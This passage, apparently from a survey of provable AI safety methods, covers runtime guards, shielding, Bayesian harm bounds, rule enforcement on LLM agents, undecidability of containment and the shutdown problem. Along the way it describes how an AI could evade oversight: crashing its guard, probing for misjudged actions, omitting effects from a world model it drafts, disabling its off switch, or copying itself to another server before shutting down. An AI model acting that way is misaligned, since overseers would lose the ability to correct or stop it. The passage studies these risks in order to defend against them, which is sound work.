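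The thesis cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, as an encouraging precedent. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence that verification can keep hackers out of a physical machine, but it does not establish that the machine will fly safely.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because programming languages and processors have fairly exact rules, so much of the world model already exists. For the same reason, success there would not settle the dispute over modelling cells, people and economies. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

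Ammann also lists as an open question how much the programme depends on good behaviour from the AI systems that help with it. No checker can detect whether a world model leaves out something important, so an AI that drafted the model could omit an effect it meant to exploit. In her earlier replies to critics, she therefore wanted human experts to write the world models with help from narrow AI systems, and to keep the models simple enough for people to audit.

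## Checking each action before it is carried out

Proving that a guard is correct can be much easier than proving anything about the system it guards. An AI running the chemical tank might take account of energy prices, delivery dates and the chemistry of each batch, using a neural network that nobody can verify. A guard on the heater needs only the current temperature and a limit on how fast the tank can warm up. It only has to rule out dangerous actions, not find a good one. A proof about the guard can cover any proposal the AI might make, just as the seL4 proof covers any program running on the kernel.

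### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have built control systems on this principle since the 1990s, under the name Simplex. A Simplex system has a complex controller that does the job well but may be impossible to verify. It also has a safety controller, which has limited performance but is simple enough to verify and, according to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), to test exhaustively. A decision module normally uses the complex controller's output and switches to the safety controller when the system is about to leave its safe range.

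The chemical tank has a limit of 50 degrees and heats by at most 3 degrees a minute. Suppose its temperature can also rise by up to 4 degrees after the heater goes off. The decision module allows another minute of heating only if the tank is below 43 degrees. After that minute the tank is below 46 degrees, so the safety controller can still keep it below 50 by turning the heater off. This proof holds for every complex controller, including one designed to overheat the tank.

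*S3A* (2012) lists uses of Simplex in pacemakers, advanced avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the backup's own proof with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

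The guard also has to be fast and reliable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. One version of Simplex therefore puts both on a separate chip from the complex controller. This separation matters even more with an untrusted AI, which could otherwise get past the guard by crashing it instead of deceiving it.

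Simplex also requires a safe action to fall back on. Turning off a heater is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller that can fly it. An AI that negotiates contracts or runs a company may have no comparable fallback.

### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how to compute a guard, which they call a shield, automatically from a specification and a rough model of the surroundings. The shield looks ahead, because blocking only the final dangerous action may be too late. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

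This small grid shows the method:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | ice | ice | pit |
| **B** | floor | floor | floor | floor |

A robot can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. On ice, any of these actions may fail, and the robot then slides one cell to the right. It must never enter the pit.

The calculation starts with every cell except the pit. It removes A3, because the robot may slide from there into the pit whatever it does. It then removes A2, because the robot may slide from there to A3. It keeps the five floor cells, because the robot can stay safely on any of them. These cells form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can always remain safe. The shield blocks the four moves that leave this region: right from A1, and up from B2, B3 and B4. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the robot onto A2, because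 no single step from there reaches the pit.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat shielding as a game in which the environment may do anything their model of it allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a breach of the specification. One version gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and another replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

In the main example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. A valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could then fill the tank. This limit is calculated, so nobody has to write it into the specification.

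They tested shields on several learning tasks:

| Task | Rule | Time to calculate the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | No collisions; in one grid, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards; shielded agents tended to learn faster |
| Driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never did |
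| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not given | Similar scores, with no breaches when shielded |
| Water tank | Never overflow or run dry; limit valve changes | Under 1 second | Both kinds of agent found the best policy, the shielded ones sooner |

These results are encouraging because the agents became safer without performing worse. However, the tasks were small, and the grid-world shields used exact models. A shield can respond quickly once it has been calculated, but calculating it can become impossible as the model grows. The game for the water tank had 602 states, whereas a model with ten quantities at 100 levels each would have 10²⁰.

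A shield also doesn't change the agent's goals. When it replaces unsafe actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training. Their guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model rules out, such as filling the tank faster than 2 litres a second. The calculation counts this as a win for the shield, so the shield no longer has to block anything. A separate monitor, like those Dalrymple and colleagues propose, would have to detect the mismatch and switch to a backup.

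Some shields allow a small risk. If each action on the ice fails one time in ten, a robot that steps onto A2 and then tries to move down has a 1 per cent chance of falling into the pit, because it would have to slip on both A2 and A3. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a model directly from the grid world's software, calculates such risks and lets users set the threshold. Nobody can generate a model of the physical world this way, so the dispute over world models applies to shields too.

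### When the guard does not know which theory is true

A guard may have several theories about what an action will do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) weight each theory by its probability given the data so far and derive limits on the risk under the true theory.

Suppose an action has a 0.001 probability of causing harm under a theory with weight 0.9, and a 0.3 probability under a theory with weight 0.1. The average is:

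0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

A guard that accepts risks of up to 5 per cent would approve the action based on this average. A cautious guard instead finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The products here are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the cautious guard uses the second theory's estimate of 0.3 and rejects the action.

If *w* is a theory's weight, *h* is its harm probability, *c* is the theory the cautious guard picks and *t* is the true one, the first bound is:

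*h*(*t*) ≤ *h*(*c*)

Once the data have given the true theory the greatest weight, *w*(*c*) is no greater than *w*(*t*). The guard chooses *c* so that *w*(*c*)*h*(*c*) is at least *w*(*t*)*h*(*t*), so *h*(*c*) cannot be smaller than *h*(*t*). The result assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, that the candidate theories make different predictions, and that the true theory is among them with a starting weight above zero. It holds after enough data, but includes no bound on how much is needed.

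An agent's actions change what it observes, so its data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for this case. The guard ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guard never underestimates the true risk.

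If both theories in the example started with weight 0.5 and we accept *δ* = 0.1, then *α* must be below 0.05. The second theory's current weight of 0.1 is enough to keep it, so the guard still uses 0.3. But if the true theory started as one of a million equally likely candidates, *α* would have to be below one in ten million. The guard would then have to consider theories with almost no support, and one of them might predict harm from nearly any action.

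If the weights in the example are right, the cautious guard refuses every such action even though about 969 of every 1,000 would be harmless. Bengio and colleagues measured the tradeoff between safety and reward in a game with ten possible actions, where the agent earned rewards but a reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. Over 10,000 games, a guard with a very small *α* refused almost every action, so there were few deaths but also little reward. With *α* close to 1, the guard rarely refused, and deaths were frequent.

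The guard also has to learn from data what counts as harm. If a camera records accidents, harm could mean any accident or only a recorded one, and both theories fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the camera. If *α* is small enough, the guard keeps considering both theories. It can then refuse the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

### Scientist AI

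Exact weights are too hard to calculate for realistic sets of theories, so Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate them. A network with goals of its own could give low estimates of harm for actions that served those goals. To address this, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without trying to influence it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the idea, and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing it.

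LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed that the drug works" from "the drug works", so the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. The system may predict that an answer would cause a panic, but training does not reward it for causing or preventing one.

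Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for the design. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guard would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They prove that:

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

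The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the dispute is about whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, to harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each user. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that this calculation is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The calculation probably overstates the rarity by a huge margin, because one failure to recognise flattery as manipulation could cause thousands of errors at once.

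They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards danger. In practice, researchers cannot calculate either quantity directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

LawZero presents the system as an ideal guard for other frontier AI. The formal argument is least complete for this use, because it does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor. An alien AI looking for an action that its guard misjudges would be sending it adversarial queries.

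Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. The July paper made the case much more precise, but it specified requirements for labelling the training data without giving a finished algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale, so LawZero's progress by then was mainly theoretical.

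### Formal rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that send email or transfer money. A guard can check these calls without understanding the model's reasoning. For example, a rule might allow a payment to an account only if the user has approved that account earlier in the session. The guard needs a record of past events to enforce this rule, because the payment request does not show whether the user approved the account.

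*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and restricts what the model can generate as it acts. On several benchmarks, the agents followed the rules in every case and caused no measured harm. They completed tasks at least as well as agents under existing guards, with a modest amount of extra computation. This is strong evidence that software can enforce a clear rule on a model that might otherwise break it, but it does not show that the rules cover everything that matters. Agent-C can use language models to write rules from ordinary prose, and these rules may leave out requirements, as Ma and colleagues found with specifications for software repairs.

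*VIGIL* (2026) checks rules about an agent's whole run by turning each decision into one question for an automatic solver. If the agent breaks a rule, the solver identifies the events responsible. *ActGov* (2026) instead condenses the history into a limited set of records before allowing or denying a call. This simplifies the check, but the records must keep every detail the rule needs. If they show that the user approved a payment but omit the receiving account, the guard cannot apply the rule above.

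Missing details are a practical problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks and finds that the details in the records matter as much as what the rule language can express.

A guard can also check an entire plan before the agent calls any tool. *Soteria* (2026) does this and then monitors the agent as it carries out the plan. It assumes that the descriptions of the tools are accurate, so the proof would not hold if a tool described as previewing a payment actually sent it. The automatic provers may also fail to finish. A guard can refuse any plan it has not verified in time, but this is safe only when waiting does no harm.

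### Harm from many permitted actions

Rules about single actions can miss harm that builds up gradually. If an agent may transfer up to £1,000 at a time, it can move £45,000 by making 50 payments of £900. A rule about the total would stop this if the guard tracks every account and every copy of the agent.

Small risks add up over many actions. In the explosion game, Bengio and colleagues included a guard that knew the true probability of harm for each action. When this guard accepted risks of up to 10 per cent, the agent still died often. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent over those steps would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per step, and a cautious guard would then refuse far more harmless actions.

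The Scientist AI paper distinguishes the risk limit for each answer from the limit for the whole period of use. Its guard measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must establish how the risks from individual answers combine. One option is a risk budget, with each answer using up part of it.

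A shield that allows no risk avoids this problem, but only for harms its model includes. Every action it permits leaves a way to avoid those harms from then on. A shield that tracked only payments and passwords would not stop an AI from gaining control of a company through hundreds of ordinary emails.

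## Theorems about what cannot be guaranteed

A shield or a proof checker checks one program or action at a time. Some researchers argue that no such check could be enough for a powerful AI, because mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. The theorems are correct, but researchers disagree about whether they apply to systems that engineers would actually build.

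### Harm and the halting problem

It can be hard to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a procedure existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the prediction is that it would stop, the contrary program loops forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, the prediction about it is therefore wrong.

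Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to harm. They take any program *T* that only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, and any input *I*. They then build a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Do something that harms people.

If *T* never stops, the new program never reaches the second step, so it does harm if and only if *T* stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given program would ever do harm could therefore also decide whether any given *T* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every *T*, so no procedure can decide harm for every program.

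The proof works for any definition of harm and any checker, even a superintelligent one. It would also work if the second step printed the letter X instead of causing harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers all such cases. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, although Alfonseca and colleagues state it as if it applied to every property of a program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a program's description having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. The exception matters because engineers can set rules for how programs are written.

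### The containment theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of its operations can harm people. Being certain that such a machine won't cause harm would require being certain about every program it might run. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that contains it.

However, the theorem uses a very strict definition of containment, under which the strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it would not. A checker could instead refuse every program that contains a harmful instruction, even one the program would never reach. This checker always refuses the two-step program above. If *T* runs forever, the refusal is a mistake, but a harmless one. If the list of harmful instructions is complete, the checker never approves a harmful program. This doesn't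 contradict the theorem, because the checker also rejects some safe programs.

Proof-carrying code is cautious in the same way, since the user rejects any program without a valid proof, even a safe one. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer, never approves a harmful program and never rejects a safe one. Designers can still prevent harm by letting the checker reject some safe programs.

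The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge also distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to calculate for reasons, and the problems they want an AI to solve are not arbitrary either. CSER accepts that the consequences of a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

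Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that restricted programs would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change because a machine that helped with these would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They are probably right about the sensors and the input. But an AI can run unrestricted calculations without having unrestricted effects. The seL4 kernel lets any program run but limits what it can access, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. A timer can end a calculation that takes too long, and a guard can check each resulting action. The guard needs a good model of the world, which is difficult to build for reasons that have little to do with Turing's proof.

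They also concede that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. Such a rate would satisfy specifications that allow a small probability of harm. As with errors in a world model, a low average rate is less reassuring if the AI looks for the cases its checker gets wrong.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) still defends the stronger conclusion, using Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that can run any program isn't unpredictable in every use. For example, a general-purpose computer that only adds up invoices is easy to predict.

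### Building only what can be checked

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and therefore propose starting with a few components that have a proved safety property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, rather than training an arbitrary AI and then trying to verify it. This produces an unlimited number of systems, all with the property.

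An AI can be designed to defeat its verifier. It contains a copy of the verifier, runs the copy on its own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" but behaves well if the verdict is "unsafe". No verifier can give a correct verdict on this AI, but a cautious one can withhold approval. Withholding approval means giving up a program that would have behaved well, which is a small loss.

An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation because it has a fixed number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. The question is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure would always give the right answer, but no one could ever finish testing every input, even if the inputs were tiny photographs.

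Melo and colleagues therefore suggest that a judge program check each output and either approve it or replace it with a safe default, much as a shield does. The judge can check only a finished output, so this arrangement can fail when an agent calls the network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. To prevent this, a counter could force the agent into one of a small number of final states after a set number of steps. They suggest about 32, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

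As an alternative, they propose giving the agent the utility function

*U* = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C* is a cost that rises with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. This would make it increasingly unattractive to carry on. The counter is the safer choice for an alien AI because it works whatever the agent wants, whereas the cost works only if the agent really does maximise *U*.

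Forcing a machine to stop does not make it safe, because it may do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues say that their method makes safety decidable but does not ensure that the machine is safe. Someone also has to write the judge, which brings back all the difficulties of specification.

### Agents that somebody has modified

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that no general test can determine whether an agent rewritten by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. For any program *P*, there is an agent that commits a violation if *P* halts and otherwise sits idle, so a general test for violations would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

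Nayebi also proves that more powerful oversight would not remove the limit. Even if overseers could consult an ideal helper that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs, the helper could not always determine whether agents that could also consult it would halt or ever misbehave.

Nayebi reports, however, that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the agent has any chance of a violation within the next *H* steps, if *H* is not too large compared with the length of the agent's description. The check can also keep the agent's weights and its users' data private, revealing only the verdict.

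As stated, the claim about speed seems too strong. Suppose an agent guesses a random answer to a hard puzzle and does harm only if the guess is right. Its chance of doing harm is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A procedure that could quickly check this for every such agent would also quickly solve many other problems, including NP-complete ones such as network verification, and most computer scientists think this is impossible. A more modest version is easy to defend. Overseers could simulate many independent runs of *H* steps and, if none contained a violation, put a statistical limit on the chance of one, just as testers can use a self-driving car's failure-free miles to limit its estimated failure rate.

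Either version leaves the agent free to misbehave at step *H* + 1. Nayebi has in mind horizons as long as those in current safety tests, which cover thousands of word fragments. An agent might work for months. Overseers could repeat the check before each new period, but they would have to pause the agent during each check.

Nayebi sees three possible responses to the general result: allow only kinds of agent that people can check, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Melo and colleagues recommend the first, but Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agent they build. This disagreement is about what developers will be willing to give up, so the theorems cannot settle it.

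### Systems that keep changing themselves

Gumbau Mezquita rejects Melo and colleagues' proposed solution. He agrees that the properties of one fixed, finite system are decidable, but points out that a self-modifying AI may become a different system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide whether a property holds for every possible finite system. The objection is weaker for an AI on a fixed machine, because it can take only finitely many forms, and stronger for an AI that can keep acquiring hardware.

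He then considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

A program's behaviour can keep changing and still be provably limited. If its successive versions print 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, a simple proof shows that no version will ever do anything except print a number. A self-modifying AI could likewise run under a checker that accepts only changes with a proof attached. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such an AI is no longer fully general, and he describes shields and proof-carrying code as sacrifices of generality. The remaining question is how much useful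 ability the AI would lose.

He also argues that having one AI supervise another cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This is a serious objection to a supervisor that judges behaviour nobody has explained. It doesn't apply to proof checking, because a small program can check proofs written by a much more capable author.

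### Löb's theorem and successor agents

Suppose an AI plans to replace itself with a better version, which will do the same in turn. Even a small chance of corrupting the AI's goals at each replacement would add up over a long chain, so the AI itself has good reason to want a proof that each successor is safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gets in the way. Let *T* be a consistent system of mathematical proof that includes basic arithmetic. People who rely on *T* assume that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that *T* can hardly ever prove this about itself. For any statement *P*:

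If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can prove that its own proofs of *P* are trustworthy only if it can already prove *P*. The argument uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Gödel showed how to construct such self-referential sentences. The argument also assumes that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* can also prove that it proves *L*, and combining this with what *L* states gives a proof of *P*.
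2. *T* can reproduce the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. Together with the assumption, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". That is *L* itself, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. By step 1, *T* proves *P*.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an AI that builds successors. The successor will be more capable, so the AI cannot list the successor's actions in advance. But it knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe. To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the AI must prove, for each possible action, "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe, so it would have to do the successor's thinking beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building one.

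One partial solution is for the AI to reason in a stronger system, consisting of *T* and an extra axiom that *T*'s proofs are trustworthy. It can then approve a successor that uses *T* alone, but that successor can approve only one that uses a weaker system still. An AI that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are trustworthy, can approve a chain of ten successors, each able to prove less than the one before.

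The AI could also check the successor's rule instead of its conclusions. It would require the successor to act only on proofs in *T* and to impose the same requirement on its own successors. Meeting this requirement is an ordinary property of a program, so the AI can prove that the successor meets it, and the chain can continue indefinitely. But no successor can adopt a better proof system, and the AI never proves that the results will be safe. People outside the chain may not mind, because they already trust that a system is sound whenever they accept a proof from Lean or Coq.

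Another approach gives up certainty. An agent that reasons with probabilities can be 99.9999 per cent confident in *T* without proving it sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he did not show that they would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results on preservation, an early step towards a theory of trustworthy successors, for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory. An agent following this theory carries out the plan that looked best before it made any observations.

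Limits on time and memory do not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited resources. The theorem can also help machines cooperate. Suppose two programs in the prisoner's dilemma can inspect each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove in *T* that the other will. If *T* proves that both cooperate, then both do. *T* can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate, and they do. Neither program needs a norm or a threat of punishment, but people cannot join such an arrangement because nobody can inspect their code.

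### Which limits bind in practice

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. Without new input, a deterministic program on it must either stop within that many steps or return to an earlier state and loop forever, and a large enough second computer could determine which.

The amount of computation is a much tighter limit. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the task to about 2⁸⁰ steps, far below the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with one megabit of memory. A million processors, each running a billion steps a second, would take about 38 years to complete 2⁸⁰ steps and about 39,000 years to complete 2⁹⁰. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, where every position has a correct verdict but nobody can search the whole game to find it. These are worst cases, and verifiers already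 settle many questions about real networks despite the NP-completeness result.

Busy beavers show that a problem with no general solution can still have solvable instances. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no single method can identify it for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, about 40 five-state programs remained unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a proof in Coq. But the difficulty grows enormously with size. The record six-state program that Alfonseca and colleagues cite writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols.

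Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, conclude from standard cryptographic assumptions that external filters alone cannot make a language model safe.

Rice's theorem, the containment theorem and Nayebi's undecidability result rule out only methods that give a correct verdict on every possible program. Löb's theorem limits an AI that insists on proving its own system of reasoning sound, but not an engineer who checks the AI from outside and is willing to assume that the system is sound. In practice, engineers must spend computation on checking and give up every safe proposal that a cautious checker cannot verify. They are likely to lose the most this way with a powerful alien AI, because its most valuable ideas may also be the hardest to check.

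## The shutdown problem

A cautious checker can still approve a harmful action if its model of the world is wrong. People would then want to switch the AI off, but a capable AI may already have disabled the switch. It could have a reason to do this even if its goal is harmless.

### Why an agent might disable its switch

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility. It earns 10 if it runs until its task is finished and 0 if people stop it first, and it expects a 20 per cent chance that they will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is:

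0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the agent gives up *c* to disable the switch, it gets 10 − *c*. This is more than 8 whenever *c* is below 2, so the agent disables the switch. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own survival to do this, because the 10 could be for winning a game of chess. If the task were worth 1,000, the agent would give up as much as 200 to disable the switch.

Raising the value of being off can create the opposite problem, in which the agent tries to get itself stopped. If the agent got 12 for being stopped, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, and the agent would give up as much as 1.6 to make sure that somebody stopped it. In this example, the incentives to prevent and to cause a shutdown both disappear only if being stopped is worth exactly 10. A method called utility indifference tries to make the two outcomes equal in this way.

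Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) puts the argument in terms of expected utility. A robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stay plugged in. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because a simple chess utility function includes no penalty for murder. The best-known short version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 2019.

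Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches. More computing power would let it search further, but it would still be choosing chess moves, and none of them disables an off switch. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can run commands on a computer or write to people, since some of those actions could affect its own off switch.

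### What a corrigible agent would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea of a corrigible agent, one that does not resist correction. They required it to:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

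They then looked for a utility function that would meet a simpler set of aims. The agent should shut down safely when somebody presses a button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass this behaviour on to any new subsystems it creates. None of the proposals they analysed met all their requirements.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrows the task further. His problem is to design an agent that:

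1. shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button
2. does not try to prevent or cause the press
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently

The agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must not try to influence whether it is pressed, and must otherwise be useful. A program that did nothing would be safe to switch off, so the difficulty is meeting all three requirements at once. The second rules out an agent whose goal is to be shut down and that frightens people into pressing the button. The third also matters for safety, because if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may build useful ones that don't.

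Thornley leaves out repairs and subsystems, but an agent could use a subsystem to get around his first requirement by copying itself to another server and then turning off the original as instructed. The definition in *Human Control* (2023) closes this gap by treating the AI's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown, and by counting a shutdown only if any subagents have stopped too.

### Thornley's first theorem: acting on a preference

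Thornley's three theorems do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they cover more agents than the calculation above. They are about prospects. A prospect is a set of possible futures, each with a probability.

In the first theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, and it then expects, say, a 20 per cent chance that people will press it. It can try to prevent the press, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent, or try to cause it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Its choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

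- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own likely next choice into account.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It doesn't care if probability moves from one prospect to another that it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
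- It prefers one result to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Thornley proves that an agent meeting these conditions will reliably try to stop the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and try to get the button pressed if it prefers to be off. Preventing the button from being pressed raises the agent's chance of staying on from 80 to 95 per cent, and by the last condition even a slight preference for staying on is enough to make it do so. The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button.

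### The second theorem: useful agents have preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two prospects in two ways. It may be indifferent, which means it finds them exactly equal and would prefer whichever one was slightly improved. Or it may have a preferential gap, which means it cannot rank them and may still have no preference after one is slightly improved. For example, somebody who cannot choose between careers in music and law may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. An agent has complete preferences if it has no preferential gaps.

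The second theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences that do not depend on the other options available. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so it ranks anything it likes more than X above Y and anything it likes less than X below Y.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one before it shuts down. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 5. It prefers a short run with 4 facts to one with 3, so it also prefers the short run with 4 to that long run. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most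 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference, and by the first theorem it would try to influence the button if it could.

Real agents will not have such tidy preferences. But the more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the more often it will care whether somebody presses the button.

### The third theorem: patience

Interfering with a button usually takes time and energy, which the first theorem does not account for. An agent might leave the button alone to save effort, but Thornley's third theorem shows why this is unreliable protection.

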